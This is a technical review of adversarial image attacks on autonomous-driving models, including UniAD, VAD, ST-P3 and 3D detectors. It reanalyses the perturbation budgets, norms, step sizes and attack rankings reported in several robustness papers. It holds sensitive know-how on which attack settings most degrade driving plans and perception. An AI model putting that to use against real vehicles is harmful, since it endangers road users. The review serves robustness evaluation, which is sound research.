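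The order of the two operations makes no difference for an L-infinity attack, because its budget and the pixel range both limit each value separately.

### The budgets of 240 and 288,000

Zhang and colleagues matched budgets by dimension when they tested UniAD and VAD on nuScenes. They set the L-infinity limit at 0.2 and derived limits of 240 for L1 and 288,000 for L2 from the size of the images. A nuScenes image measures 1,600 by 900 pixels, or 1,440,000 in all, and the two numbers come out as follows:

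0.2 × √1,440,000 = 0.2 × 1,200 = 240

0.2 × 1,440,000 = 288,000

The square root belongs to L2, so 240 fits the L2 budget and 288,000 the L1 budget, the reverse of the paper's wording.

The order of the L1 and L2 budgets matters. On the 0-to-1 scale, an L2 budget of 288,000 would impose no limit, because changing every value in all six camera images from black to white gives an L2 norm of only about 5,091. On the 0-to-255 scale, it would allow a root-mean-square change of about 57 levels, whereas the L-infinity attack is limited to a fifth of a level. An L1 budget of 240 would be extremely tight on either scale.

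The most likely explanation is that the researchers swapped the numbers in the text but used them correctly in the code. The measured damage can't confirm this, because the L2 attack harmed UniAD's plans less than L-infinity PGD did, but harmed VAD's plans more.

Even in the right order, the budgets don't fully match. The calculation counts pixels, but each pixel has three colour values, and the models take in six images at a time. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 0.2 is therefore larger than 240 or 288,000 suggests. The following comparison is a calculation from the image size, and Zhang and colleagues do not give these percentages:

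| What one budget covers | Values | L2 norm of a full 0.2 perturbation | 240 as a share | L1 norm of a full 0.2 perturbation | 288,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, colours not counted | 1.44 million | 240 | 100% | 288,000 | 100% |
| One image, three colours | 4.32 million | 416 | 58% | 864,000 | 33% |
| Six images, three colours | 25.92 million | 1,018 | 24% | 5,184,000 | 6% |

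The paper does not specify whether each budget covers one image or all six. Either way, the L-infinity budget allows perturbations that the L1 and L2 budgets both rule out, so it no longer fits inside them. Even a perfect L1 or L2 search could therefore find a weaker attack than the L-infinity search, because its budget is too small.

Whether the L1 attack would be weaker depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread over the image. Suppose one budget covers all six images on the 0-to-1 scale. Under the linear approximation, the L-infinity attack raises the loss by 0.2 times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. An L1 budget of 288,000 can change 288,000 values, or 1.1 per cent of the total, from black to white or from white to black. The L1 attack is therefore stronger if the most influential 1.1 per cent of values hold more than a fifth of the total absolute gradient. If those values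 start at mid-grey, each can move only half as far, so the budget covers 2.2 per cent of the values, and these must hold more than two fifths of the total for the L1 attack to be stronger.

Ignoring the pixel range, the L2 attack is stronger only if the root-mean-square gradient entry is more than 4.2 times the average entry. Whether that is true depends on the network and the scene, not on the choice of norm.

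The L1 and L2 budgets also allow much larger changes to individual pixels than the L-infinity limit does. On the 0-to-1 scale, an L1 budget of 288,000 is enough to turn a black square about 310 pixels wide completely white in one image, and an L2 budget of 240 is enough for a square about 139 pixels wide. The L-infinity attacker could change each pixel in either square by at most 51 levels.

An attacker with an L2 budget doesn't have to concentrate the change in a few values. A budget of 240 spread evenly over six images changes each value by about 12 levels. A single L2 step from the original image changes a value by more than the L-infinity attack's 51 levels only where its gradient entry is more than 4.2 times the root-mean-square entry.

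These numbers also apply only to images of this size. ST-P3 shrinks each image to 224 by 480 pixels, and changing every channel value in one resized image by 0.2 gives an L1 norm of 64,512. Reusing the L1 budget of 288,000 would allow more than four times that much total change.

### Which scale the 0.2 belongs to

All these comparisons use the 0-to-1 scale for 0.2, which makes it equal to 51 brightness levels. On the 0-to-255 scale, it would be a fifth of one level. Zhang and colleagues describe 0.2 as common practice on ImageNet, but neither value matches the budget of 16 levels that Dong and colleagues used there. A budget of 51 levels is about three times as large, and a fifth of a level is an eightieth as large.

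UniAD's input uses the larger range. Its released configuration reads in values from 0 to 255 and subtracts 103.53 from blue, 116.28 from green and 123.675 from red. It then divides by 1, which leaves the scale unchanged. A blue value therefore reaches the network between −103.53 and 151.47. If the attack code adds its perturbation at this point, a limit of 0.2 is a fifth of a level.

VAD's original trained weights need the same treatment. Its developers later changed the default normalisation and warn that the original weights give wrong results with it, so anyone repeating an attack on VAD has to check which normalisation the weights need.

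The limits Zhang and colleagues used in their defence suggest which scale they meant. They trained UniAD on attacked images with an L-infinity limit of 0.8, and also tried 0.4, 1.6 and 3.2. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.8 is 204 levels, enough to destroy almost everything in a photograph, and 1.6 and 3.2 exceed the entire range from black to white. On UniAD's input scale, the same limits run from less than half a level to just over three levels, which is a sensible range for such an experiment. The 0.2 in their tests is therefore more plausibly a fifth of a level.

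*RobustE2E*, which has several researchers in common with that paper, gives some evidence for the opposite reading. It describes the JetBot perturbation, whose limit was probably about two and a half levels, as milder than those in its digital tests. That is correct if the digital limit was on the 0-to-1 scale, which makes it 51 levels. If the digital limit was instead a fifth of a level, the JetBot limit was more than ten times larger, unless it was really a hundredth of one level. The two papers may have used different scales, and an exact answer would need the attack code.

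The amount of damage doesn't reveal which scale was used either, because even a tiny perturbation can do a lot of damage. Zhu and colleagues attacked BEVFormer, a detector whose bird's-eye-view encoder UniAD also uses. They define an image as all six camera views in three colours, with values from 0 to 255. Perturbations of at most 0.2 levels on that scale cut BEVFormer's mAP from 37.0 to 12.4 with FGSM and to 10.3 with ten-step PGD.

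Changes this small exist only while the image is stored as decimal numbers. Rounding to whole levels removes any perturbation with a peak change below half a level, including Zhu and colleagues' attacks at 0.1 and 0.2. An attacker must therefore add the perturbation after the last rounding step or use a larger budget. A budget of one full level would be enough, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests, PGD with that budget reduced BEVFormer's mAP to 1.6.

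On the 0-to-255 scale, rounding to whole levels would erase every perturbation within Zhang and colleagues' L-infinity limit of 0.2. Their L2 budget of 240 could still change 57,600 values by one level each, or a single value by 240 levels. Their L1 budget of 288,000 could change 288,000 values by one level each, or about 1,129 values from 0 to 255. But if the attacker spread either budget evenly over all six images, each value would change by less than a tenth of a level, and rounding would erase the whole perturbation.

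The effect of clipping also depends on the scale. With a limit of 51 levels, an L-infinity attacker can't make the full upward change to any value above 204, which includes much of a bright sky. With a limit of a fifth of a level, clipping affects only values already at 0 or 255. The clipping range must also match the normalisation. Clipping UniAD's normalised input to between 0 and 1 would destroy the image even without an adversarial perturbation.

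### "A much larger overall perturbation"

*RobustE2E* reports that, under the same budget, L1 and L2 attacks are significantly weaker than attacks under the L-infinity norm, "which results in a much larger overall perturbation to the image pixels". The paper thus attributes the difference to the size of the perturbation, but "which" could refer to either the L-infinity norm or the L1 and L2 attacks.

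The table below gives the largest changes each set of budgets allows over six full-size images, with values on the 0-to-1 scale. A total change of 1 equals turning one value from black to white.

| Budgets (L-infinity, L2, L1) | Largest peak change | Largest total change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.18 million, 1,018, 0.2 |
| 0.2, 240, 288,000 | 0.2, 1, 1 | 5.18 million, 1.22 million, 288,000 |
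| 0.2, 1,018, 5.18 million | 0.2, 1, 1 | 5.18 million for all three |

If "which" refers to the L-infinity norm, the sentence is true of total change under the first two sets of budgets but false under the third, where all three norms allow the same total. The word "overall" also supports this reading.

If "which" refers to the L1 and L2 attacks, the sentence can be true only of peak change, and only if their budgets exceed 0.2. It would then mean that these attacks were weaker even though they could change individual pixels more. If every norm has the same ε, L1 and L2 attacks cannot exceed the L-infinity attack in either respect.

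*RobustE2E* gives a uniform limit of 0.2 for all its attacks and mentions no conversion. Taken literally, this means the first set of budgets, under which an L1 attacker could change one of nearly 26 million values by 0.2 or divide that amount among several. Such an attack is very unlikely to be nearly as severe as FGSM, which changes almost every value by the full 0.2, yet the researchers place the L1 and L2 attacks in the same band of severity as FGSM. They probably enlarged the L1 and L2 budgets, as Zhang and colleagues did, in which case "the same perturbation budget" means budgets they regarded as equivalent.

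## The case that multi-step L-infinity attacks are the most dangerous

*RobustE2E* ranks its attacks by the threat they pose to driving models. Among the ordinary image attacks, MI-FGSM and L-infinity PGD rank above FGSM, L1 PGD and L2 PGD. The researchers' own module-wise attack, which also perturbs the data passing between modules, ranks above all five.

The two attacks in the upper tier take several steps under an L-infinity budget. FGSM takes only one step, and L1 and L2 PGD use other norms. The ranking therefore depends on two claims: that several steps do more damage than one, and that an L-infinity budget does more damage than an L1 or L2 budget. Researchers have tested the first claim on many models. Support for the second comes mainly from this benchmark.

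### Tests on UniAD and ST-P3

The researchers attacked UniAD and ST-P3 in open loop on the validation split of nuScenes, with full access to both models' gradients. They set the maximum perturbation at 0.2 for every attack and gave the multi-step attacks five steps. They tried other limits but published only what they call representative results. The researchers do not explain how they converted 0.2 for the L1 and L2 attacks, or name the loss that the five ordinary attacks increase.

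| Attack | UniAD planning error | UniAD collision rate | UniAD tracking (AMOTA) | ST-P3 planning error | ST-P3 collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 m | 0.00% | 0.576 | 1.58 m | 0.09% |
| FGSM | 2.05 m | 0.00% | 0.116 | 1.58 m | 0.51% |
| MI-FGSM | 2.41 m | 1.98% | 0.061 | 3.05 m | 0.56% |
| L-infinity PGD | 2.33 m | 1.14% | 0.068 | 3.37 m | 1.15% |
| L1 PGD | 1.26 m | 0.39% | 0.332 | 1.70 m | 0.43% |
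| L2 PGD | 1.22 m | 0.00% | 0.276 | 1.56 m | 0.26% |

MI-FGSM and L-infinity PGD raised the planning error most on both models, by 1.2 to 1.8 metres. L1 and L2 PGD never added more than about 0.17 metres, and ST-P3's error was slightly lower under L2 PGD than without an attack. MI-FGSM and L-infinity PGD also produced the highest collision rates on both models.

The results don't show whether momentum helps. MI-FGSM led L-infinity PGD by 0.08 metres on UniAD and trailed it by 0.31 metres on ST-P3. The two attacks may also have used different starting points and step sizes, which the paper doesn't give for either.

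UniAD's scores without an attack are surprisingly good. Hu and colleagues reported an AMOTA of 0.359 when they introduced the model, compared with 0.576 here, and their planner had some collisions without an attack. One possible explanation is that the benchmark used only part of the validation split, although the paper doesn't mention a subset. Using fewer frames would make the collision rates less reliable. The gap between 1.98 and 1.14 per cent is about 50 plans on the full split of about 6,000 frames, but would be about five on a tenth of those frames. The paper gives no error bars or repeated runs for these scores.

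### Why a widespread perturbation might do more damage

*RobustE2E* attributes the strength of L-infinity attacks to a larger overall perturbation. A driving model builds its view of the road from many objects and features across several images. An L-infinity attacker can disturb all of them at once, while an L1 attacker who uses part of the perturbation budget on a pedestrian in the left-hand camera has less left for the lorry ahead. A planner that can cope with one missing vehicle might still fail when there are errors all around the car.

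UniAD's tracking scores fit this account. The three L-infinity attacks left AMOTA at 0.116 or lower, while L1 and L2 PGD left it at 0.332 and 0.276.

Zhu and colleagues found a way that many small changes could disrupt a bird's-eye-view model. They compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, a detector that uses the same image-feature network but builds no bird's-eye-view grid. Ten-step PGD with a limit of one brightness level changed the image features of both detectors by almost the same amount. But in BEVFormer's grid, the perturbation produced strong responses in areas with no objects, and the detector then reported many objects that weren't there. Zhu and colleagues concluded that a grid covering all the surrounding space contains redundant features that an attack can corrupt.

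UniAD uses BEVFormer's encoder, so it may produce the same false responses. But the evidence for these responses comes from inspecting example images, and Zhu and colleagues used only the L-infinity norm in their pixel-wide attacks. Their finding explains how a widespread perturbation does damage, but it doesn't show that a concentrated one would do less.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, compared widespread and concentrated changes more directly by either perturbing the whole image under an L-infinity limit or placing a computed patch on each object. They concluded that whole-image attacks tend to do more harm, and reasoned that patches have less effect because they alter only part of the image.

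Their averages support this only for some attacks. The whole-image version left a lower mAP on 16 of 17 model variants when the attacks aimed to corrupt objects' positions, orientations and speeds, but the patches left a lower mAP on 11 of the 17 when the attacks aimed to change objects' class labels. The two versions didn't have matching budgets, since a patch may change its pixels by any amount, and the averages combine several patch sizes and numbers of steps. Still, the results show that an attack can do severe damage without changing the whole image.

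Perturbation size also can't explain why FGSM is in the lower tier. FGSM makes almost the largest total change that an L-infinity budget allows, so L-infinity PGD and MI-FGSM must do better because they perturb the image in better directions.

### Differences within the lower tier

On UniAD, single-step FGSM raised the planning error by 0.97 metres, more than three quarters of the increase from five-step L-infinity PGD. L1 and L2 PGD raised it by 0.17 and 0.14 metres, almost nine tenths less than L-infinity PGD. FGSM was therefore much closer to the upper tier than to the other attacks in its own tier. Switching PGD to an L1 or L2 budget reduced the added error far more than replacing its five steps with FGSM's single step.

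On ST-P3, FGSM changed the planning error by two millimetres, while L-infinity PGD more than doubled it. The number of steps therefore seems to matter far more on ST-P3 than on UniAD.

ST-P3's perception score under FGSM is also odd. *RobustE2E* measures perception by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. The average was 38.11 per cent both without an attack and under FGSM. L-infinity PGD reduced it to 8.32 per cent, and even L2 PGD reduced it to 34.36. Yet the collision rate under FGSM rose from 0.09 to 0.51 per cent, so the attack seems to have had some effect on the plans. The unchanged perception score could be a copying error, or the single step may have failed on this model. Either way, FGSM's place in the lower tier depends heavily on this one result.

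The paper's explanation for why UniAD is more robust than ST-P3 doesn't fit the FGSM results either. The researchers argue that UniAD's several tasks compensate for one another's errors. The L-infinity PGD results are consistent with this, as the attack added 1.25 metres to UniAD's planning error and 1.78 to ST-P3's. But FGSM added almost a metre to UniAD's error and nothing to ST-P3's. The two models also take images of different sizes and may normalise them differently, so a limit of 0.2 may not allow the same change in brightness for both.

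Scores for UniAD's intermediate modules give a better reason to group FGSM with L1 and L2 PGD. The benchmark measures motion forecasting error as the average distance between a road user's actual path and the closest forecast path. This error was 0.49 metres without an attack, 0.93 under L1 PGD, 0.96 under L2 PGD and 1.03 under FGSM, but 1.35 under L-infinity PGD. L1 and L2 PGD nearly doubled the forecasting error but raised the planning error by no more than 16 per cent.

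The L1 and L2 attacks were therefore weak against the plan but not against the model as a whole, so it is even less likely that the L1 budget was literally 0.2.

The attacks rank differently by collision rate than by planning error. On UniAD, L1 PGD added much less planning error than FGSM, but its collision rate was 0.39 per cent and FGSM's was zero. On ST-P3, MI-FGSM's planning error was almost 1.5 metres higher than FGSM's, but its collision rate was only 0.05 percentage points higher, or about three plans in 6,000. Only L-infinity PGD's collision rate differs clearly from the others on ST-P3.

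### One step against ten on 3D detectors

Tests on 3D detectors show the effect of the number of steps separately from that of the norm. Zhu and colleagues attacked several detectors with FGSM and ten-step PGD under the same L-infinity budgets, from 0.1 to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives mAP for three of them. FCOS3D detects objects in each image separately. BEVDet and BEVDepth estimate depth and transfer image features to a bird's-eye-view grid. Each pair of numbers gives the score under FGSM, then under PGD.

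| Budget (levels) | FCOS3D | BEVDet | BEVDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 29.8 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| 0.1 | 25.9 / 25.4 | 17.9 / 17.2 | 21.6 / 21.0 |
| 0.2 | 23.4 / 21.8 | 13.7 / 11.6 | 16.7 / 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 19.6 / 14.6 | 8.7 / 5.7 | 10.9 / 7.0 |
| 1 | 16.9 / 9.3 | 6.1 / 3.3 | 7.9 / 3.7 |
| 2 | 14.9 / 5.2 | 4.7 / 1.8 | 6.2 / 1.8 |
| 4 | 14.2 / 2.6 | 3.9 / 0.8 | 5.3 / 0.8 |
| 8 | 13.9 / 1.2 | 3.4 / 0.2 | 4.6 / 0.3 |

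PGD did more damage than FGSM in every case, but at the smallest budget the difference was less than one point. Over such a short distance, a single gradient is accurate enough that recomputing it gains little. As the budget grew, FGSM's effect levelled off while PGD's kept growing. On FCOS3D, raising the budget from 2 levels to 8 lowered the score under FGSM by only one point, from 14.9 to 13.9. Under PGD it fell from 5.2 to 1.2, leaving the detector almost useless.

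On two other detectors, FGSM became less effective at large budgets, as it had on Dong and colleagues' image classifiers. DETR3D's mAP rose from 9.7 at 2 levels to 12.3 at 8, and BEVFormer's rose from 5.4 to 6.6. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the highly non-linear loss of 3D detectors. None of the camera-only detectors recovered in this way under ten-step PGD.

The gap was even wider on BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. When only the camera images were attacked, at a budget of 8 levels, FGSM reduced the detector's mAP from 68.5 to 50.6, and PGD reduced it to 7.5. A researcher who ran only FGSM might have concluded that lidar largely protects the detector.

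These results also help to interpret *RobustE2E*, whose limit of 0.2 could mean a fifth of a brightness level or 51 levels. A fifth of a level would match the second budget in the table, where FGSM caused 80 per cent of PGD's loss of mAP on FCOS3D and almost 90 per cent on BEVDet and BEVDepth. FGSM did similarly well on UniAD, where it added about 77 per cent as much planning error as L-infinity PGD, although planning error and mAP measure different things. A limit of 51 levels would be far beyond the range that Zhu and colleagues tested, and a single step might be much less reliable there. The gap between one step and several depends on the budget, so a ranking from one budget may not hold at another.

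FGSM and PGD can also cause different kinds of error. In Al Islam and El-Wakeel's tests on a small robot car, FGSM mainly made the detector mistake objects for background, while PGD also made it mistake stop signs and traffic lights for vehicles. A missed car and a false car could lead a planner to opposite manoeuvres, and precision and mAP can't be used to predict which manoeuvre would result.

### When ten steps do less than one

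More steps do not guarantee a stronger attack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, tested FGSM, ten-step PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) against two single-camera detectors on nuScenes, with an L-infinity limit of 5. The detectors were FCOS3D and Probabilistic and Geometric Depth, which they call PGD-Det to avoid confusion with the attack. C&W treats the search for a perturbation as a general optimisation problem and, in its original form, balances the perturbation's size against a loss based on class scores.

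As expected, PGD did more damage than FGSM on FCOS3D, reducing mAP to 3.9 compared with 8.3. On PGD-Det the order reversed, with mAP at 19.6 under PGD and 8.8 under FGSM. It would be surprising for PGD's ten steps to do so much worse than FGSM's single step if both attacks could use the whole perturbation budget.

A likely cause is the step size. Li and colleagues don't report it for these results, but they used the same limit and random start as Xie and colleagues, whose step size was 0.1. Ten such steps can move a pixel value by at most 1 from its starting point, a fifth of the limit, while FGSM moves it by the full 5. Li and colleagues also found that PGD did more damage to both detectors as they added steps, which is consistent with the attack having stopped too early.

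This may not be the whole explanation, because PGD did beat FGSM on FCOS3D with the same number of steps. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on that detector, PGD with a budget of one level did more damage than FGSM with a budget of eight. Better perturbation directions can make up for a much smaller budget on some detectors, though PGD-Det may not be one of them.

Xie and colleagues' tests on the same two detectors help to separate step size from the number of steps. They ran ten-step APGD, the version of PGD that adapts its own step size, with an initial step of 1, large enough to reach the limit in five steps. The following mAP scores include their FGSM and C&W attacks on class labels:

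| Attack | FCOS3D, Li and colleagues | PGD-Det, Li and colleagues | FCOS3D, Xie and colleagues | PGD-Det, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.3 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Ten-step PGD | 3.9 | 19.6 | not given | not given |
| Ten-step APGD | not given | not given | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| C&W | 2.6 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 9.2 |

Xie and colleagues compared APGD with FGSM on five detectors, including PGD-Det, and APGD did more damage to all five. On PETR, which also combines several camera views, APGD reduced mAP to 0.9, while FGSM reduced it to 7.1. The PGD-Det result suggests that ten steps can do more damage to that detector than one if the steps are large enough, though APGD's use of momentum and its return to the best image so far may also contribute. Xie and colleagues ran their attacks on a small subset of nuScenes, so small differences between the two papers' scores mean little.

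The C&W results are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues found that C&W was the strongest attack on both detectors, which would rank an optimisation attack above PGD. Xie and colleagues found it about as effective as FGSM, even though it takes many more steps. C&W has more settings than FGSM, including the weight given to the perturbation's size, and different settings could explain the disagreement.

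### Evidence from steering angles and predicted paths

Detector scores don't measure planning, so the advantage of multi-step attacks also needs testing on driving outputs. *UniAda* (2026) compares its own attack with four others on end-to-end models that predict steering. FGSM was the weakest of the four on average. On simulated videos with a driving model called CILRS, the new attack changed the steering angle by about 29.2 degrees in the intended direction. FGSM changed it by only about one degree, and the other three attacks by between about 16.6 and 22.6 degrees.

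The number of steps alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because the attacks also differ in design. The score counts steering in the wrong direction as negative, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a small average. The result still adds to the evidence that FGSM alone is a poor test of a steering model.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares FGSM with PGD on several kinds of model that predict a vehicle's path. Its main measure is the distance between the end of the predicted path and the end of an expert driver's path. PGD increased this distance much more than FGSM on every kind of model, often by over 5 metres and by nearly 8 at the worst junctions. These attacks altered numerical descriptions of the traffic scene, not camera images. The results therefore support using several steps against path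 prediction, but don't show how much damage a camera perturbation could do.

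## The case that L1 and L2 attacks look weak because of how they were run

The damage an attack does is only a lower bound on the damage possible within its perturbation budget, because a better search might find a more harmful perturbation. When L1 and L2 PGD barely change a driving model's plan, the model may be resistant to such perturbations, or the search may have missed the harmful ones. Research on image classifiers gives good reason to suspect that the search missed them, especially under the L1 norm.

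### A stronger L1 search

PGD has a standard form for L-infinity and L2 budgets, but not for L1. The two earlier L1 versions that Croce and Hein examined waste part of the budget because they project onto the L1 ball first and then clip to the pixel range. In simulations, the waste was greatest when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, and SLIDE, one of the two attacks, changes fewer than that per step on CIFAR-10.

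The exact projection avoids this waste. It subtracts the same amount from every change, as the ordinary L1 projection does, but also caps each change at the distance left before the pixel reaches black or white. The amount subtracted is the one that makes the capped changes add up to the budget. The exact projection takes about as long to compute as the ordinary one.

L1-APGD, Croce and Hein's L1 version of APGD, also makes its steps sparser as it goes, so the search begins broadly and later concentrates on a few influential values. After each regular check, each step changes two thirds as many values as the best perturbation so far. The step length starts at the full budget. If the number of values per step has hardly fallen since the last check, the attack divides the step length by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. Otherwise it returns to the full length and resumes from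 the best image found.

Croce and Hein compared L1-APGD with SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, giving each attack 100 steps and an L1 budget of 12. On 11 of them, accuracy was 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points lower under L1-APGD than under SLIDE. On two classifiers where they also varied the number of steps, 25 steps of L1-APGD reduced accuracy more than 100 steps of either older attack. SLIDE did better only on a classifier whose defence hides useful gradients. It reduced accuracy there to 33.3 per cent, compared with 41.4 for L1-APGD, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.2.

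A single badly chosen setting can matter more than the choice between these attacks. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with five different shares of values changed per step, on a classifier that was 88.7 per cent accurate without an attack:

| Share of values changed per step | Accuracy under SLIDE |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 0.3% | 23.6% |
| 1% | 14.2% |
| 3% | 17.0% |
| 10% | 59.4% |

A researcher who tried only the 10 per cent setting would have concluded that the classifier resists L1 attacks fairly well. The best share also varies with the classifier and the image size. Croce and Hein tuned the share to 0.1 per cent for ImageNet, a tenth of the usual CIFAR-10 setting. Camera images from nuScenes are much larger than those in ImageNet, so a share taken from either dataset could be a poor choice for a driving model.

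### How much implementations differ

*AttackBench* shows how common such problems are. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 attack implementations from six software libraries and from the attacks' original developers. Of these, 21 were for L1, 42 for L2, 33 for L-infinity and 6 for L0, which counts how many values change. They tested all of them on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and a selection on four ImageNet classifiers. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, although the runs it lists add up to 650.

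Each implementation kept its default settings and could make up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark counted the passes from outside the attack's code and saved the best image found. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD, it repeated the search at different budgets to find the smallest that worked.

Cinà and colleagues then plotted each classifier's accuracy against the size of the perturbation. They built a reference curve from the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation found for each image. An attack scores 100 if its curve matches the reference, and less if it needs larger perturbations. The table compares the best score in each norm with the scores of plain PGD, which had five implementations under L-infinity, five under L2 and two under L1.

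| Norm | Undefended classifier: best attack | Undefended classifier: PGD | Defended classifier: best attack | Defended classifier: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 99.5 | 77.4 to 96.9 | 99.8 | 94.6 to 97.9 |
| L2 | 98.9 | 51.4 to 96.1 | 98.4 | 29.4 to 94.9 |
| L1 | 97 | 47 to 48 | 97 | 52 to 55 |

Under L-infinity, most versions of PGD came close to the best known attack. Under L2 the result depended heavily on the library, and under L1 both versions scored only about half as much as the best attack. On the defended classifier, PGD from the Foolbox library scored 94.6 for L-infinity, 86.4 for L2 and 52 for L1. Using PGD for all three norms, as the driving studies do, may therefore favour L-infinity.

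An attack with a low score can still succeed. Foolbox's L1 PGD eventually fooled both classifiers on every image, but usually needed a larger perturbation than the best attacks. A search like this would look weak at a fixed budget, as in the driving studies.

Small details in the code explain some of the differences. On the undefended classifier, the original L1-APGD scored 96, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 12. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random starts, which defaults to five in the toolbox and one in the original. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. They note that none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

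These results all concern image classifiers, and neither paper tested a detector or a planner. The scores are based on whether each label is right or wrong, so they can't be converted into metres of planning error. The results do show that PGD with default settings is a much less reliable test of L1 and L2 budgets than of L-infinity budgets.

### Planning errors on UniAD and VAD

Zhang and colleagues tested all three norms on UniAD and VAD, with full access to the models' gradients. They used an L-infinity limit of 0.2 and L1 and L2 budgets derived from it, which don't fully match it. Their iterative attacks took five steps, and they restarted each attack five times from random points. These are the average planning errors for the undefended models:

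| Attack | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 m | 0.73 m |
| FGSM | 2.18 m | 0.96 m |
| MI-FGSM | 2.47 m | 1.12 m |
| L1 PGD | 1.56 m | 1.11 m |
| L2 PGD | 1.62 m | 1.24 m |
| L-infinity PGD | 2.43 m | 0.93 m |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 m | 1.35 m |

On UniAD, the L-infinity attacks did much more damage than L1 and L2 PGD, as they did in *RobustE2E*. But L1 PGD added 0.48 metres to the planning error here, compared with 0.17 in *RobustE2E*, and L2 PGD added 0.54 metres, compared with 0.14. L-infinity PGD added similar amounts in both papers, 1.35 and 1.25 metres. UniAD's error without an attack was 1.08 metres in both, and the papers share several researchers and the same nominal limit of 0.2. The L1 and L2 results therefore seem to depend much more than the L-infinity results on details such as the budget conversion and the number of restarts.

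The order changes on VAD, where L2 PGD added 0.51 metres, more than any other attack except AutoAttack. L1 PGD added 0.38 metres, almost the same as MI-FGSM. L-infinity PGD added the least, 0.20 metres, slightly less than single-step FGSM.

The L-infinity limit can't explain L-infinity PGD's weak result on VAD, because MI-FGSM had the same limit and every perturbation it found was also available to PGD. The attack that searched poorly on VAD was therefore an L-infinity attack. L2 PGD raised VAD's error by 70 per cent, which also contradicts any general claim that L1 and L2 attacks leave plans intact.

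AutoAttack was the strongest attack on both models, which suggests that a better search helps. But the paper doesn't state which norm limited AutoAttack, or how the researchers adapted a loss designed for class scores to a model that outputs a path. If AutoAttack used the L-infinity limit, L-infinity attacks were the strongest on VAD too, though only by 0.11 metres.

### Why L-infinity PGD did so little to VAD

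A poor step size could be responsible. In a separate experiment on UniAD, Zhang and colleagues set the step for L-infinity PGD to a fifth of the limit. With steps that short, the attack often stops before reaching the limit, and restarting from another random point doesn't solve the problem. However, L-infinity PGD beat FGSM by 0.25 metres on UniAD, so if the attack used the same settings on both models, short steps must matter much more on VAD. The paper gives no step sizes for L1 or L2 PGD.

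The attacks may also have raised a loss that doesn't track planning error. Zhang and colleagues don't say which loss these attacks used. If it was the sum of all the model's losses, L-infinity PGD could have raised that sum more than FGSM did while disturbing the planned path less. Comparing the loss each attack reached would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the planning error.

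Zhang and colleagues suggest that VAD's vector-based design may make it more resilient, though they are discussing attacks that also alter the model's internal features. General resilience to image attacks should have weakened every attack, but only the L-infinity attacks were much weaker on VAD. L1 PGD added 0.38 metres to VAD's error and 0.48 to UniAD's, and L2 PGD added 0.51 and 0.54. VAD's design might resist small changes spread over the whole image but not larger, more concentrated ones, although no experiment in the paper tests this.

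Input size could produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues calculated the L1 and L2 budgets from full-size nuScenes images. If VAD's software halves an image's width and height before the attack adds its perturbation, the image has a quarter as many values. The same L1 budget would then allow four times the average change per value, and the same L2 budget would allow twice the root-mean-square change, while the L-infinity limit would stay the same. This would strengthen the L1 and L2 attacks on VAD without any difference in how the model processes the road. The paper doesn't give either model's input size.

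For these image attacks, the paper doesn't vary the step size, the objective or the input size, so it can't rule out any of the three as an explanation. It also doesn't report how much the results for the undefended models vary across repeated runs, so differences as small as the 0.03 metres between FGSM and L-infinity PGD on VAD may mean little. L2 PGD's lead of 0.31 metres over L-infinity PGD is harder to dismiss.

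### Training against one norm

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it trains, so that it learns to give the right output despite the attack. Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions of UniAD against FGSM and against PGD in each norm, then attacked all of them. The table gives the planning error in metres.

| Attack in the test | No adversarial training | Trained on FGSM | Trained on L1 PGD | Trained on L2 PGD | Trained on L-infinity PGD |
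|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.47 |
| MI-FGSM | 2.47 | 2.06 | 2.44 | 2.28 | 2.13 |
| L1 PGD | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| L2 PGD | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| L-infinity PGD | 2.43 | 1.99 | 2.28 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15 | 2.68 | 2.48 | 2.31 |

Training UniAD on L1 PGD raised its planning error under L1 PGD from 1.56 to 1.70 metres, the worst result of the five versions. Training on L2 PGD raised the error under L2 PGD from 1.62 to 1.69 metres. Among the three versions trained on PGD, the one trained on L-infinity performed best under L1 and L2 attacks as well.

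Part of the increase comes from worse planning even without an attack. Training on L1 PGD raised UniAD's error without an attack from 1.08 to 1.41 metres. L1 PGD then added 0.29 metres, compared with 0.48 on the original model. The training therefore reduced the attack's effect, but by less than it raised the error without an attack.

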